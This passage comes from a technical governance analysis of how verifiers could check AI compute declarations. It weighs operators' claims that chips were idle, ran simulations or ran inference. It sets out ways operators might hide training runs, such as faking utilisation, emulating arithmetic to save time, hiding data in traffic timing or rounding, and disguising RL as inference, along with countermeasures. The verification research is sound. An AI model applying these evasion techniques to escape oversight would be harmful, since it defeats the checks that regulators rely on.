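| **Total** | **26.5** | **9.5, or 12.5 with the abandoned run** | **7.5 from the items named** |

The 50,000 H100s in the earlier example would need about five months to do all this computation at 40% utilisation. A verifier who estimated the cluster's output correctly would get 26.5, more than two and a half times the threshold. But if the abandoned run doesn't count, the main model's total is 9.5. The teacher's is 5, so both are below the threshold and the operator has no run to declare. The gap is lawful, and better satellite images or power meters wouldn't close it.

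Whether the operator broke the rule depends on whether the abandoned run counts. If it does, the total is 12.5 and the operator should have declared the main model. The EU's list doesn't mention abandoned runs, and the answer may depend on whether anything from the run survives in the finished model.

Even if the abandoned run is excluded, the operator has little room for error. An estimate of 9.5 with a 30% margin is compatible with a true figure of 12.35, well above the threshold of 10. The total also depends on how the exploratory experiments are classified. They used 8, and if just 7% of that computation produced parameters or private data that went into the main model, the total would pass 10. The verifier would therefore have to check what the experiments produced, even if the operator had correctly described the other 93% as research.

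## The claim that the chips were idle

An operator whose cluster could have trained a large model may say that the chips were idle. "Idle" can mean four things, which affect different terms in the formula C = N × L × H × U. If chips are in a warehouse, or in racks without electricity, the verifier should leave them out of N, the number of chips. If someone has reserved chips but isn't using them, L, the working time, is shorter. If chips compute far below their peak speed, U, the utilisation, is lower.

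| Condition of the chips | Power draw | Records to expect |
|---|---|---|
| In storage | None | Delivery papers and a warehouse inventory, but no job logs |
| Installed without power | None at the rack | Installation records and an unfinished power connection, but no job logs |
| Reserved but not computing | Low and steady, though higher if a program is loaded | A reservation or lease with little or no activity |
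| Computing far below peak | Often high | Ordinary job logs showing slow progress |

An operator that claims low utilisation admits that the chips did some work, so the dispute is about how much. That is much harder to settle than whether the chips were switched on.

An idle chip's power draw can depend on whether a program is loaded. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power and activity of 756 Nvidia chips at a university every second for 31 days. One model, the L40S, drew about 35 watts with no program loaded ("deep idle") and about 110 watts with a program loaded but almost no activity ("execution-idle"). In the second state, power stayed high even after 34 minutes of inactivity. The researchers suspect that the chip keeps its clock running fast so that it can resume work quickly.

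### How much capacity goes unused

The best-known reports of unused capacity come from China. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that over 500 AI data centres were launched there in 2023 and 2024, that over 150 were operating, and that up to 80% of the new computing resources were unused. Many were in remote areas with cheap electricity, too far from users for services that need a fast response. The 80% figure is weak evidence because it is an upper limit and, according to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*, came from local sources. But the problem seems to have lasted, as The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* (May 2026) still described many Chinese data centres as idle, which it attributed to speculative building and competition between governments.

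In the United States, chips have sat idle because of a shortage of electricity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2025 that the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in, TechRadar reported. Amazon has the same problem on a larger scale, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), which draws on internal emails obtained by Business Insider. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia server racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion a month after that. Some of its sites lacked the power to run them, so it stored racks in warehouses. An Amazon spokesperson called this "best business practice".

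Amazon used to take ownership of racks when they reached a data centre, but now does so earlier. A verifier that tracks chip sales would therefore find that Amazon owned more chips than its data centres contained, even if there was no violation. The verifier could check this explanation by visiting warehouses and comparing serial numbers.

There is less evidence on chips installed without power. The Amazon reports describe sites with space for racks but not enough electricity, which is a reason to leave the racks in a warehouse rather than install them. The reports on China don't establish whether the unused machines were switched off or merely had no customers.

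Reserved chips are often idle. Lei and colleagues found that in university jobs lasting at least two hours, chips spent 61% of their time working, 24% in deep idle and 15% in execution-idle, when a program is loaded but the chip is waiting. While a program was loaded, chips serving a model to users were in execution-idle 61% of the time, compared with about 13% for chips used in training. These shares may not hold elsewhere, because a university runs more short and experimental jobs than a company does. When the researchers replayed request patterns from commercial services, the idle share varied from 14% to 76%.

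A general glut or power shortage affects which explanations are believable, but it doesn't show that a particular operator's chips were idle. Long Yue's Chinese account of the Amazon documents, *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, gives an index price of $6.01 an hour for renting Nvidia's B200 chip in October 2026, about 40% above its low in January. At that price, an operator that says it had no electricity is more credible than one that says it had working chips but couldn't find customers.

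### Low utilisation

Engineers measure utilisation in two ways. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires, while hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts everything the chip executes, including repeated calculations:

MFU = required FLOP per second ÷ peak FLOP per second

HFU = executed FLOP per second ÷ peak FLOP per second

If a developer recomputes all its activations, an MFU of 30% corresponds to an HFU of about 40%. The EU guidelines don't count recomputation, so a verifier applying them should use MFU for U.

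Neither figure is the same as the "GPU utilisation" shown in monitoring software. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that this reading can stay high while MFU drops because the chip is waiting for data from memory. An operator can therefore truthfully report both that its chips were busy nearly all the time and that their MFU was 15%.

Low MFU is common. The Information reported in 2026 that xAI had an MFU of about 11% on some 500,000 Nvidia chips, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called this appallingly low but said most competitors had difficulty exceeding 40%. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) examined 608 training jobs on H100s in a commercial cluster and found a mean MFU of 25.1%, with wide variation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training on Nvidia's newer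 B300 chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Meta achieved a higher MFU of 38–43% when it trained Llama 3.1 on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026).

These figures have a large effect on the worked example, in which 50,000 H100s run for 90 days. At 100% utilisation, the cluster would deliver about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Utilisation | Basis | Compute in 90 days (FLOP) |
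|---:|---|---:|
| 10% | Hypothetical | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 11% | xAI's chips | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 18% | Beam, including restarts | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 25.1% | Mean of 608 jobs | 9.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | Original example | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 43% | Llama 3.1, upper figure | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |

The claimed utilisation alone can therefore determine whether the cluster falls above or below the 10²⁶ threshold. The mean utilisation of the 608 jobs would put it just below.

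Chips can be poorly utilised for ordinary reasons. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15–35% utilisation for the first stage of training and less for reinforcement learning, which involves generating a lot of text. They add that research tends to use chips less efficiently than a final training run because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between experiments.

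Low utilisation does less to rule out a training run above the threshold if the fleet is very large. If all of xAI's 500,000 chips were H100s, they would still deliver 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 11% utilisation. One efficient training job on a fleet that size could also exceed the threshold without raising the average above 11%, if the other jobs were inefficient enough. At 11%, the 50,000-chip cluster would deliver too little compute for such a run.

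### Compute accounting

Uncertainty about utilisation also complicates compute accounting, the adding up of verified uses, because utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%. Baker and colleagues propose three ways to deal with this, all of which require another check that the declared work took place, such as re-execution, in which the verifier reruns a sample of it.

The simplest approach is to assume that the operator ran its declared work efficiently. The verifier counts the chip-hours in which the chips were active, then calculates how many of them the declared work should have needed:

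Chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × MFU)

The assumed MFU should again be high, because otherwise an operator could finish a job in 50 hours, declare that it took 100 and use the other 50 for hidden training.

This can make an honest operator look guilty. Suppose the operator in the example used its whole cluster for 90 days to train a declared model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at an MFU of 21%. That run took practically all of the cluster's 108 million chip-hours. But Baker and colleagues describe an MFU of about 50% as common in training, and a verifier that assumed 50% would calculate

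(8 × 10²⁵) ÷ (3.56 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) ≈ 45 million chip-hours.

The other 63 million would be unexplained. At 50% utilisation they would be enough for 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the verifier couldn't rule out a hidden run above the threshold, even though the operator had merely trained its model inefficiently.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier use data from similar jobs or a theoretical model of the hardware to estimate the best MFU achievable in practice, rather than use a large overestimate. In this example, assuming 40% would leave room for only 7.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Given the 2026 evidence, 50% looks high for many operators, but the verifier should be careful about assuming much less, since Meta reached 43%.

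They also suggest that the verifier help the operator become more efficient, perhaps with compensation. An operator would have some reason to accept, since it would get more work from the same chips. But governments might object to giving a rival technical help, and the help would improve future accounts without explaining the past 90 days.

#### Estimating operations from power

A verifier could instead estimate the total operations from the electricity the chips used. It would multiply power at each moment by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy:

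Total hardware FLOP = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

P(t) is the power draw and e(t) is the chip's energy efficiency, in FLOP per joule. The verifier compares this total with the declared work, adjusted for repeated calculations:

Hardware FLOP accounted for = declared model FLOP × (HFU ÷ MFU)

Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP while its chips execute 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of recomputation. If the verifier assumes a ratio of executed to declared compute of 1, a third of the executed work is unexplained. A ratio of 1.5 would account for all of it, but recomputing every activation would not require that much, so the verifier should ask what else the chips repeated.

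The most cautious assumption is a ratio of 1, meaning no computation is repeated. Honest operators that recompute to save memory would fail this test, so Baker and colleagues propose a rule limiting the ratio. Banning recomputation would simplify the accounts but make training considerably less efficient. For inference, the two measures are normally equal, so the problem doesn't arise.

Energy efficiency is a more serious difficulty. It depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, the location of the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to estimate how much hidden computation a power reading might not rule out. In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116% of the machine's full capacity for the declared type of work. The figure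 can exceed 100% because the operator may use a faster number format for the hidden work. With the strictest additional checks, it fell to 5.9%.

If these percentages applied to the example cluster, the strictest checks would leave room for about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well under the threshold. Power readings alone would leave room for several times the threshold.

Power readings are more useful against a claim that the chips were completely idle. Much of the room for cheating comes from declared work, which an operator can run on less energy than the verifier has to allow for. An operator that declares no work can't save energy this way. It can exploit only the uncertainty about how much power cooling, communication and the idle chips use.

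#### Matching physical signatures

The verifier can also avoid estimating operations altogether and check whether the chips behaved as the declared work should make them behave:

Chip-hours accounted for = chip-hours with the expected physical signature

A signature might be a pattern over time in power draw or in the data entering and leaving the servers. The verifier could learn what to expect by running the declared job on similar chips that it trusts. An inefficient operator does better under this approach, because a slow job with a matching signature still accounts for all its chip-hours.

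A dishonest operator could try to compress a job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature. Baker and colleagues consider this an open problem. Evidence on detecting training is somewhat encouraging. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers as the power study, describes a method that caught at least 96% of undisguised runs in simulated power data.

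Signatures complement the assumption of efficient execution, because an operator who finds a way to exceed the assumed MFU may also produce an unexpected pattern of power or data. A verifier could use chip-hour accounting for the whole cluster and examine signatures where the result is inconclusive.

### Evidence for an idle claim

If the chips were powered on, the best evidence that they were idle is a continuous record of power draw near the idle baseline. The verifier should establish that baseline by measuring the same servers with no programs loaded. A daily average is not enough, because a chip that kept a program loaded all day without computing could use as much energy as one that computed hard for a few hours and spent the rest of the day in deep idle, with no program loaded. The verifier could reasonably give full credit only for time in deep idle, and require operators to unload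 their programs to claim it.

A few ordinary meters could record a whole data centre's power consumption, but that total includes cooling and other equipment. Cawley (2026), in *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*, reports Nvidia's claim that as little as 60% of a data centre's power goes to AI work, with 10% lost to failures and restarts. Nvidia is a vendor with an interest in the subject, but its figures illustrate why a building's total power use is a poor guide to its computation. Baker and colleagues suggest metering the power supply to each server and protecting the meters with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Inspectors would also look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

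Racks without power need seals that show whether anyone has connected or moved them. The verifier has to attach the seals when the idle period begins, because a seal can't show what happened before it was attached. For chips in storage, the verifier should also record the serial numbers.

Surprise checks prevent an operator from shutting down hidden work before inspectors arrive. If a tenth of the supposedly unpowered servers were running, inspectors who checked only 44 at random would find at least one running server 99% of the time.

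Billing records should show the unused chips as unsold capacity, although they may miss work the operator did for itself. The operator should also be able to explain why it accepted the loss. In the example, leaving the cluster idle for 32 days would leave 38.4 million chip-hours unused. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the rental prices Denain and Wu assumed for a similar chip, the operator would lose about $58 million to $115 million in income. An operator that really lost that much should have correspondence that predates the verifier's questions and discusses a delayed power connection, a cancelled contract or a failed attempt to find customers.

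## The claim that the work was scientific computing

An operator that admits its chips were busy can still deny that they ran AI. AI chips were developed from graphics processors and suit any task that repeats the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. *Exhibiting GPU-Centric Communications* (Namashivayam, 2025) lists uses of large supercomputers built from such chips. Besides neural networks, these include weather modelling, fluid mechanics, astrophysics, genome analysis and molecular dynamics, which calculates how the atoms in a material or a protein move.

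Operators could also claim rendering (producing images from a 3D scene) or cryptocurrency mining, but both are odd uses for an expensive AI chip. The H100 lacks the ray-tracing units that speed up rendering. Bitcoin miners use chips built only for mining, and Ethereum, once the main currency mined with graphics chips, ended mining in 2022. An operator that says it used 50,000 H100s for either purpose for a month should be able to explain why it chose such expensive hardware.

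### How simulation differs from AI work

Most simulations use 64-bit numbers (double precision, or FP64) because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can work with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and recent AI chips are much faster with these. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) gives peak speeds for two Nvidia chips. The B200 can do 40 trillion 64-bit operations per second and 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones. The newer B300 can do only 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, but 10,000 trillion 8-bit ones.

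The type of chip is therefore evidence for or against the claim. An operator that claims to have run 64-bit simulations on B300s would have been using chips about a thirtieth as fast as B200s for that work. This isn't conclusive, because some simulations, including much of molecular dynamics, can rely mostly on 32-bit numbers.

Numerical precision also affects the accounts. Even at their 64-bit peak, 50,000 B200s would complete only 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A verifier that assumed 8-bit arithmetic would estimate over a hundred times as many. Verifiers should credit simulations by the chip-hours they use, even if they complete few operations.

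A chip can also emulate 64-bit arithmetic. The Ozaki scheme splits a 64-bit matrix multiplication into a dozen or so low-precision ones and combines the results. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends the method to 4-bit units. A simulation that uses it runs on the same parts of the chip as a neural network, so a lack of native 64-bit operations doesn't disprove the operator's claim.

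Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that the technique suits less than 10% of scientific computing, namely programs dominated by large, dense matrix multiplications. They work for AMD, whose MI355X has nearly twice the B200's native 64-bit speed, so they have an interest in the answer. But they argue convincingly that many simulations consist mostly of other kinds of arithmetic. Precision should remain a useful signal for most simulations.

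Scientific computing and training also differ in how chips exchange data. In a typical fluid simulation, each chip handles one region of space and swaps boundary values with the chips handling neighbouring regions. In training, chips combine their parameter updates across the whole group. *Tools-CC-Bench* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts typical transfers in scientific computing at hundreds of megabytes to tens of gigabytes. Training that splits a model across chips often involves transfers of only tens of megabytes, repeated up to thousands of times in each step. But training that gives each chip different data involves transfers of several to tens of gigabytes, which overlaps with the scientific range. The verifier therefore has to know when transfers happen and between which chips, as well as how large they are.

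Simulations mostly communicate through the Message Passing Interface, while AI programs use libraries such as Nvidia's NCCL. Fan and colleagues group AI for science with language models because both use the AI libraries. Software and network traffic can therefore help distinguish a simulation from a neural network, but they don't show whether the neural network forecasts rain or writes text. Power consumption is even less informative. Ansari notes that it can't, on its own, distinguish AI training from climate simulation or molecular dynamics.

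### Where simulation ends and training begins

The term "scientific computing" covers both calculating a protein's movements from the forces between its atoms, which is not training however long it takes, and training a neural network to predict the protein's shape. An operator that says only that its chips were doing scientific computing therefore hasn't yet told the verifier whether they were training a model.

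Read literally, a definition of training as computation that changes a model's parameters would also cover the tuning of climate simulations. Scientists adjust the parameters of these simulations, such as those for how clouds form, to match observations. A rule could avoid this small problem by referring only to neural networks and other models that learn most of their behaviour from data. Some simulations now contain a neural network in place of one component. Training that network would still count, and using it inside the simulation would be inference.

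Suppose the 50,000 H100s in the earlier example simulate the atmosphere for 60 days and then train a weather model on the results for 30 days. At 40% utilisation, the training uses 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if the operator truthfully says the earlier work was a simulation, it might be wrong to leave that work out of the model's total. The EU's general rule includes compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the simulation produced the training data.

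A cluster might also alternate between simulation and AI training. A laboratory might simulate some materials, train a network on the results, use the network to choose the next materials, and repeat. Such arrangements will probably become more common. A November 2025 US executive order put the Department of Energy in charge of an AI platform for science that draws on federal computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*.

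When a cluster alternates between simulation and training, the operator should classify its chip-hours by use, because a single label for the cluster would be wrong half the time. The verifier must add up the training hours across the gaps, because a developer can save a partly trained model and resume days later. If the example cluster trained one model on alternate days, its 45 days of training at 50% utilisation would use 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under a threshold of 10²⁶. Where the operator can't separate simulation from training on the same chips, a cautious verifier would count the whole period as training.

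### Narrow and biological models

An operator that admits it trained a scientific model may argue that the rule doesn't cover such models. In the EU, this will often be correct, because the 10²³ FLOP criterion for general-purpose models covers only those that generate language, images or video. One of the European Commission's examples of a model outside the rules is trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to model weather patterns or physical systems. A chess model trained with the same compute is also outside. A model that only transcribes speech is outside too, even though it produces text and exceeds the compute figure, because it can do only one narrow task. However, an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose without meeting the criterion.

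The EU's 10²⁵ threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so a pure weather model seems to fall outside the rules however much compute its training used.

This makes the label "weather model" useful to a dishonest operator, but a verifier with access to the model can check it fairly easily. A weather network usually takes in grids of temperature, wind and pressure and produces later grids, whereas a language model works with tokens. Without access to the model or its training data, a verifier can't confirm the label, because the FLOP total would look the same for either kind of model.

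The United States took the opposite approach to biology. Executive Order 14110, as published in the Federal Register, applied its lower threshold of 10²³ operations to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that such models cause concern because they can evaluate mutations and generate proteins, genes and longer stretches of genome. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how the virus would escape immunity and to speed up vaccine development, but someone could misuse the same abilities.

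The order didn't define "primarily". It also referred only to sequences, so a model trained on simulated protein movements, which are recorded as lists of atomic positions, would arguably have fallen under the general threshold. Regulators never settled these questions. The Commerce Department's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), left biological models to a separate survey, and the order lapsed a few months later.

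A threshold this low also makes compute accounting impractical on a large cluster. At 50% utilisation, the 50,000 H100s would reach 10²³ operations in 67 minutes, so the verifier would have to account for practically every hour to exclude a biological run.

### Checking a non-AI workload

Baker and colleagues list several ways to deal with non-AI work on AI chips. Which ones are suitable depends largely on how secret the work is. Nuclear weapons simulation is probably the hardest case, since a government won't show a rival its code or results.

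| Method | Public science | Weapons simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Run the work on other chips | Possible, but may be slow or costly | Best option |
| Do the task with a neural network | Suits some tasks | Unlikely to help |
| Use a check designed for the workload | Good | Only if the state accepts a secure joint facility |
| Classify the code or data movement | Good as supporting evidence | Code review fails, and traffic may reveal secrets |
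| Disclose the work openly | Best option | Fails |

Moving a simulation to ordinary processors leaves no AI chip time to explain. This doesn't help with the past 90 days, but a state could agree to it in advance for classified work. The replacement chips have to be poor at AI, which rules out some obvious candidates, such as AMD's MI355X. It is excellent at 64-bit arithmetic but can also do 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

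If a state insists on using AI chips for classified work, the verifier could limit the size of the cluster instead of inspecting what it runs. A cluster of 6,000 H100s at 50% utilisation would need over a year to complete 10²⁶ FLOP. The state could still run some secret simulations, and the limit would hold as long as the state couldn't link the cluster to others. If the threshold were 10²³ FLOP, the limit wouldn't work because the cluster would reach the threshold too quickly.

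Replacing the simulation with a neural network lets the verifier use its methods for AI workloads. A weather service might do this for routine forecasts, though it would still have to declare the network's training where the rules require it. But scientists often need the simulation itself.

#### Checks designed for the workload

Baker and colleagues suggest a check modelled on proof-of-learning, a form of re-execution for training runs. For a simulation, the operator would save the state at regular intervals and give the verifier a digital fingerprint of each saved state before learning which interval will be checked. The verifier would choose an interval at random, run the declared code from the saved state at its start on chips it trusts, and compare the result with the next saved state.

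Rounding makes the comparison harder, because computers can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. In simulations of chaotic systems such as the weather, these differences grow. Baker and colleagues recommend avoiding the problem in neural network inference by switching to integers, but few simulations could switch as easily. The verifier could instead repeat only short intervals and accept small differences, or require code that fixes the order of operations. It could also check the physics with little compute, for instance by testing whether a closed system's total energy stays constant.

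A correct result doesn't prove how long the work took. An operator could declare a matrix-heavy simulation in native 64-bit arithmetic, secretly run it with the faster Ozaki scheme, and use the time saved for training. Świrydowicz and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum speed-up of about 9 times on a B200 and 641 times on a B300. Real gains are smaller and many programs would gain nothing, but the verifier should still time its own run using the fastest method available.

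Rendering is easier to check because the verifier can reproduce a few frames chosen at random. Mining produces its own proof of work, but the proof doesn't identify the machine that produced it, so an operator could buy the same output from a specialised mine elsewhere.

#### Classification

The verifier can also check the code for steps that update a neural network, and look for signs of training in the data moving between chips and the layout of the network connecting them. These methods are less reliable for unusual models because, as Scher and Thiergart caution, some forms of classification depend on how developers train today's language models. Few tests have used real simulations. Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) distinguished AI from non-AI work by electrical current, but its non-AI examples were an idle chip and short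 routines such as sorting, not complete scientific programs.

### What a public research centre could show

Open disclosure is simplest for a public supercomputing centre. Such a centre typically awards chip-hours to outside scientists after reviewing their proposals. Each award records the project, its purpose and its allowance, and usually predates any dispute with a verifier. Project accounts show how many hours each team used. Publications describe the results, and if the scientists release their code and input data, the verifier can repeat some of the calculations.

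None of these documents is enough alone, because an award only records a plan, publications may take years to appear, and failed simulations often don't lead to a publication. Together they are much stronger evidence because they come from different people. To hide a large training run among them, the centre would need many outside scientists to lie about their own projects, or would need to invent projects that no scientist in the field had heard of. The verifier must still read the project descriptions, since an award for "protein science" could be used to train a protein model.

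The verifier wouldn't have to check every project. Suppose a centre says the 50,000 H100s spent all 90 days on simulations. At 50% utilisation, a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 47 days, so at least 52% of the claimed chip-hours would be false. If the verifier picked seven chip-hours at random and traced each to its project, the chance that at least one was false would be over 99%. For a 99% chance of catching a 67-minute biological run, it would have to trace almost 9,000 chip-hours.

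## The claim that the work was inference

An operator can admit that its chips ran neural networks but deny that they trained any. This is harder to judge than a claim that the chips ran simulations, because training and inference often use the same models and much of the same arithmetic.

### How training differs from inference

Training a language model repeats three steps:

1. In the forward pass, the chips feed text through the model's layers, and the model gives a probability for each possible next token. Comparing these with the token that really came next gives the loss, a measure of the model's error.
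2. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the layers and calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. These results are the gradients.
3. In the optimiser update, the chips combine the gradients from the whole batch of text and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The optimiser, the procedure that sets the size of each adjustment, usually keeps running averages of earlier gradients.

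The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and the update adds little.

Inference uses only the forward pass. The chips calculate the probabilities of possible next tokens, pick one, add it to the text and repeat. They don't need gradients, and the parameters don't change. An operator could give the verifier digital fingerprints of the parameters from before and after a period to show that one copy of a model hadn't changed, but this wouldn't rule out training on another copy.

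### Inference inside training

Reinforcement learning uses all three steps, but it also includes a lot of inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop. The current model generates several answers, called rollouts, to each task in a batch. A program or another model scores them, and the trainer uses the scores to update the parameters. The updated model then answers the next batch of tasks.

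Published figures for the share of time spent generating rollouts range from about half to over 90%. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements of roughly 70% and 85%, and over 90% where answers are long. They measured 49% in their own runs, or 58% with longer reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) gives 70% for answers of up to 16,000 tokens. In tests on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, *SRT* (2026) found an average of 65% across four training algorithms, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found at least 50%. Leading companies' own figures may differ.

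Most of these figures are shares of time, and generation's share of FLOP can be much smaller. Generation takes so long because the chips must keep reloading the model's parameters from memory. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so a developer that trains on every token it generates spends only about a quarter of its FLOP on generation. If it generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, that share rises to about 77%.

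If the operator in the worked example ran only reinforcement learning for 90 days and spent 70% of that time on rollouts, it could truthfully say that its chips had spent 63 days on inference.

A verifier with access to the servers could still find signs of reinforcement learning. Developers generate rollouts with the same software they use to serve customers, but for rollouts they usually request several answers to each task and may record the probability of every token. They also keep updating the model's parameters. According to *SortedRL*, one round of generation for a leading model with 32 billion parameters typically takes 15 to 20 minutes, so new parameters could arrive several times an hour. A company serving customers has little reason to replace its model that often.

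Synthetic data generation leaves fewer signs, because the model can stay fixed for weeks and the job looks much like a customer's request to summarise a million documents.

### A definition by destination

The same forward pass can serve a customer or help train a model, so a rule could classify inference by how its outputs are used. Inference would count as part of training if its outputs were later used to update any model's parameters.

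| Work | Usual destination of the outputs | Part of training? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | The customer | No, unless someone trains on the conversations |
| The company's own agents | Code, reports and other finished work | No, unless someone trains on the agents' records |
| Evaluations | Staff who read the scores | No, unless the scores become rewards |
| Synthetic data | A training dataset | Yes, once someone trains on it |
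| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | The next parameter update | Yes |

The test works well in ordinary cases but needs refining. If a company's AI agent writes a better training program, its output influences a model's parameters, but so does the work of every human programmer on the project. A workable rule would cover only outputs that enter training as data or scores. Using an evaluation to choose the best of five finished models would then still count as inference, because the scores don't change any of the models.

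The rule should also apply to a whole generation job rather than to each output, as the EU guidelines do for private synthetic data.

Customers are a harder problem because one could buy a million answers and secretly train its own model on them. The seller's chips would then have contributed to training without the seller's knowledge. It seems fairer to count this compute toward the customer's model, and to hold the seller responsible only if it knew of the plan or helped arrange it.

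#### Evidence from later and elsewhere

The biggest difficulty is that whether the work was inference depends on how its output is used, which may happen months later in another building. Even a perfect record of the cluster's activity can't show what someone will do with a stored file.

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, show how much such a file can contain. They ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and saved the rollouts, then trained the original model to imitate the saved answers without telling it which were correct. In several settings, the last batch, 0.1% of the rollouts, was enough to recover most of the gains. On one set of logic puzzles, the original model scored 71.9 percentage points below the fully trained one, while the model trained on the last batch scored 0.9 points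 below it. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches to recover most of its gains in school mathematics.

Someone still had to carry out the original run, but most of its benefit could then be transferred as text, and the later training could look like a minor fine-tuning job. Sheng and colleagues also found that one model's rollouts can train another, so tracking only the original model isn't enough.

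The verifier therefore needs evidence from outside the cluster and from after the files were generated. It could keep fingerprints of the files and require operators to show where the data for later models came from. This would work for declared models if nobody had reworded the text, but not for a secret training run elsewhere, because nobody would declare its data. Where the files go is a sensible basis for deciding what counts, but on its own it gives the verifier little to inspect when they are generated.

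### Recording and re-running the work

A verifier can check sooner whether the outputs came from the model the operator declared, but it needs a record that the operator can't change later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that intercepts all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The device calculates hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data, and sends only these to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends, so the operator can confirm that none of its secrets leave.

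The operator might try to hide messages in the timing of the traffic or in unused parts of its addressing information, so the device evens out the timing and overwrites those parts.

Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must produce the matching data, and a secure facility runs the declared model again on the recorded inputs. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

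1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreported 0.1% of its records. The required number of checks doesn't grow with the size of the cluster.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a similar procedure for a company worried about theft of its model. The company logs each input and output, the versions of the model and code, and the random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. A separate server re-runs a random selection, because a thief who could predict which outputs it would check could hide the stolen data in the others.

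Re-execution can expose reinforcement learning that an operator claims is inference. The rollouts come from a changing model, so an operator that declared one fixed model would fail the check. Declaring new parameters every 20 minutes would reveal the training. Generating synthetic data with a fixed model, however, would pass every time.

#### Small numerical differences

As with simulations, rounding can make a re-run differ slightly from the original. If the verifier has to tolerate these differences, an operator can use the tolerance to hide messages in the outputs or do extra work alongside the declared work.

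Much of this tolerance may be unnecessary. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs matched exactly when they used the same type of chip, software, number format, division of the model between chips, and batch size (the number of requests the chip handles together). The exceptions were certain routines for models compressed to integers. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes while a server is running, and recording it takes one whole number per forward pass. Cankaya also reproduced the calculations of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so the verifier may not need the operator's hardware.

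Batch size affects rounding, so the last digits of a chip's results can sometimes reveal that it handled more requests than the operator declared. But when Cankaya's test models processed prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the results stopped depending on batch size. With prompts that long, rounding wouldn't reveal the extra requests.

#### Limiting unexplained information

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a design that limits how much hidden information an operator could send out. All traffic passes through a device that records commitments to it, which are fingerprints that prevent the operator from changing its account later. The verifier then picks an output at random and measures how well a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it.

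In information theory, a token to which the computation gave probability p leaves this much unexplained:

−log₂ p bits.

If the verifier predicts a token with probability one half, the token can carry one bit of hidden information, enough to send a secret yes or no. At 99%, it can carry only about 0.014 bits. A verifier that knows the random seed can often predict the token almost perfectly.

Limiting the volume of text isn't practical for a busy service. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, in their summary of the research on model theft, estimate that inference servers generate about a terabyte of tokens a day, which is also the size of a trillion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers. If the operator could disguise parameters as all of that text, it could send out a model of that size in a day. If only 1% of the text were unexplained, this would take 100 days. But a useful batch of rollouts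 is far smaller than a large model, so a limit that prevents the operator from sending out the parameters may still allow it to send out training data.

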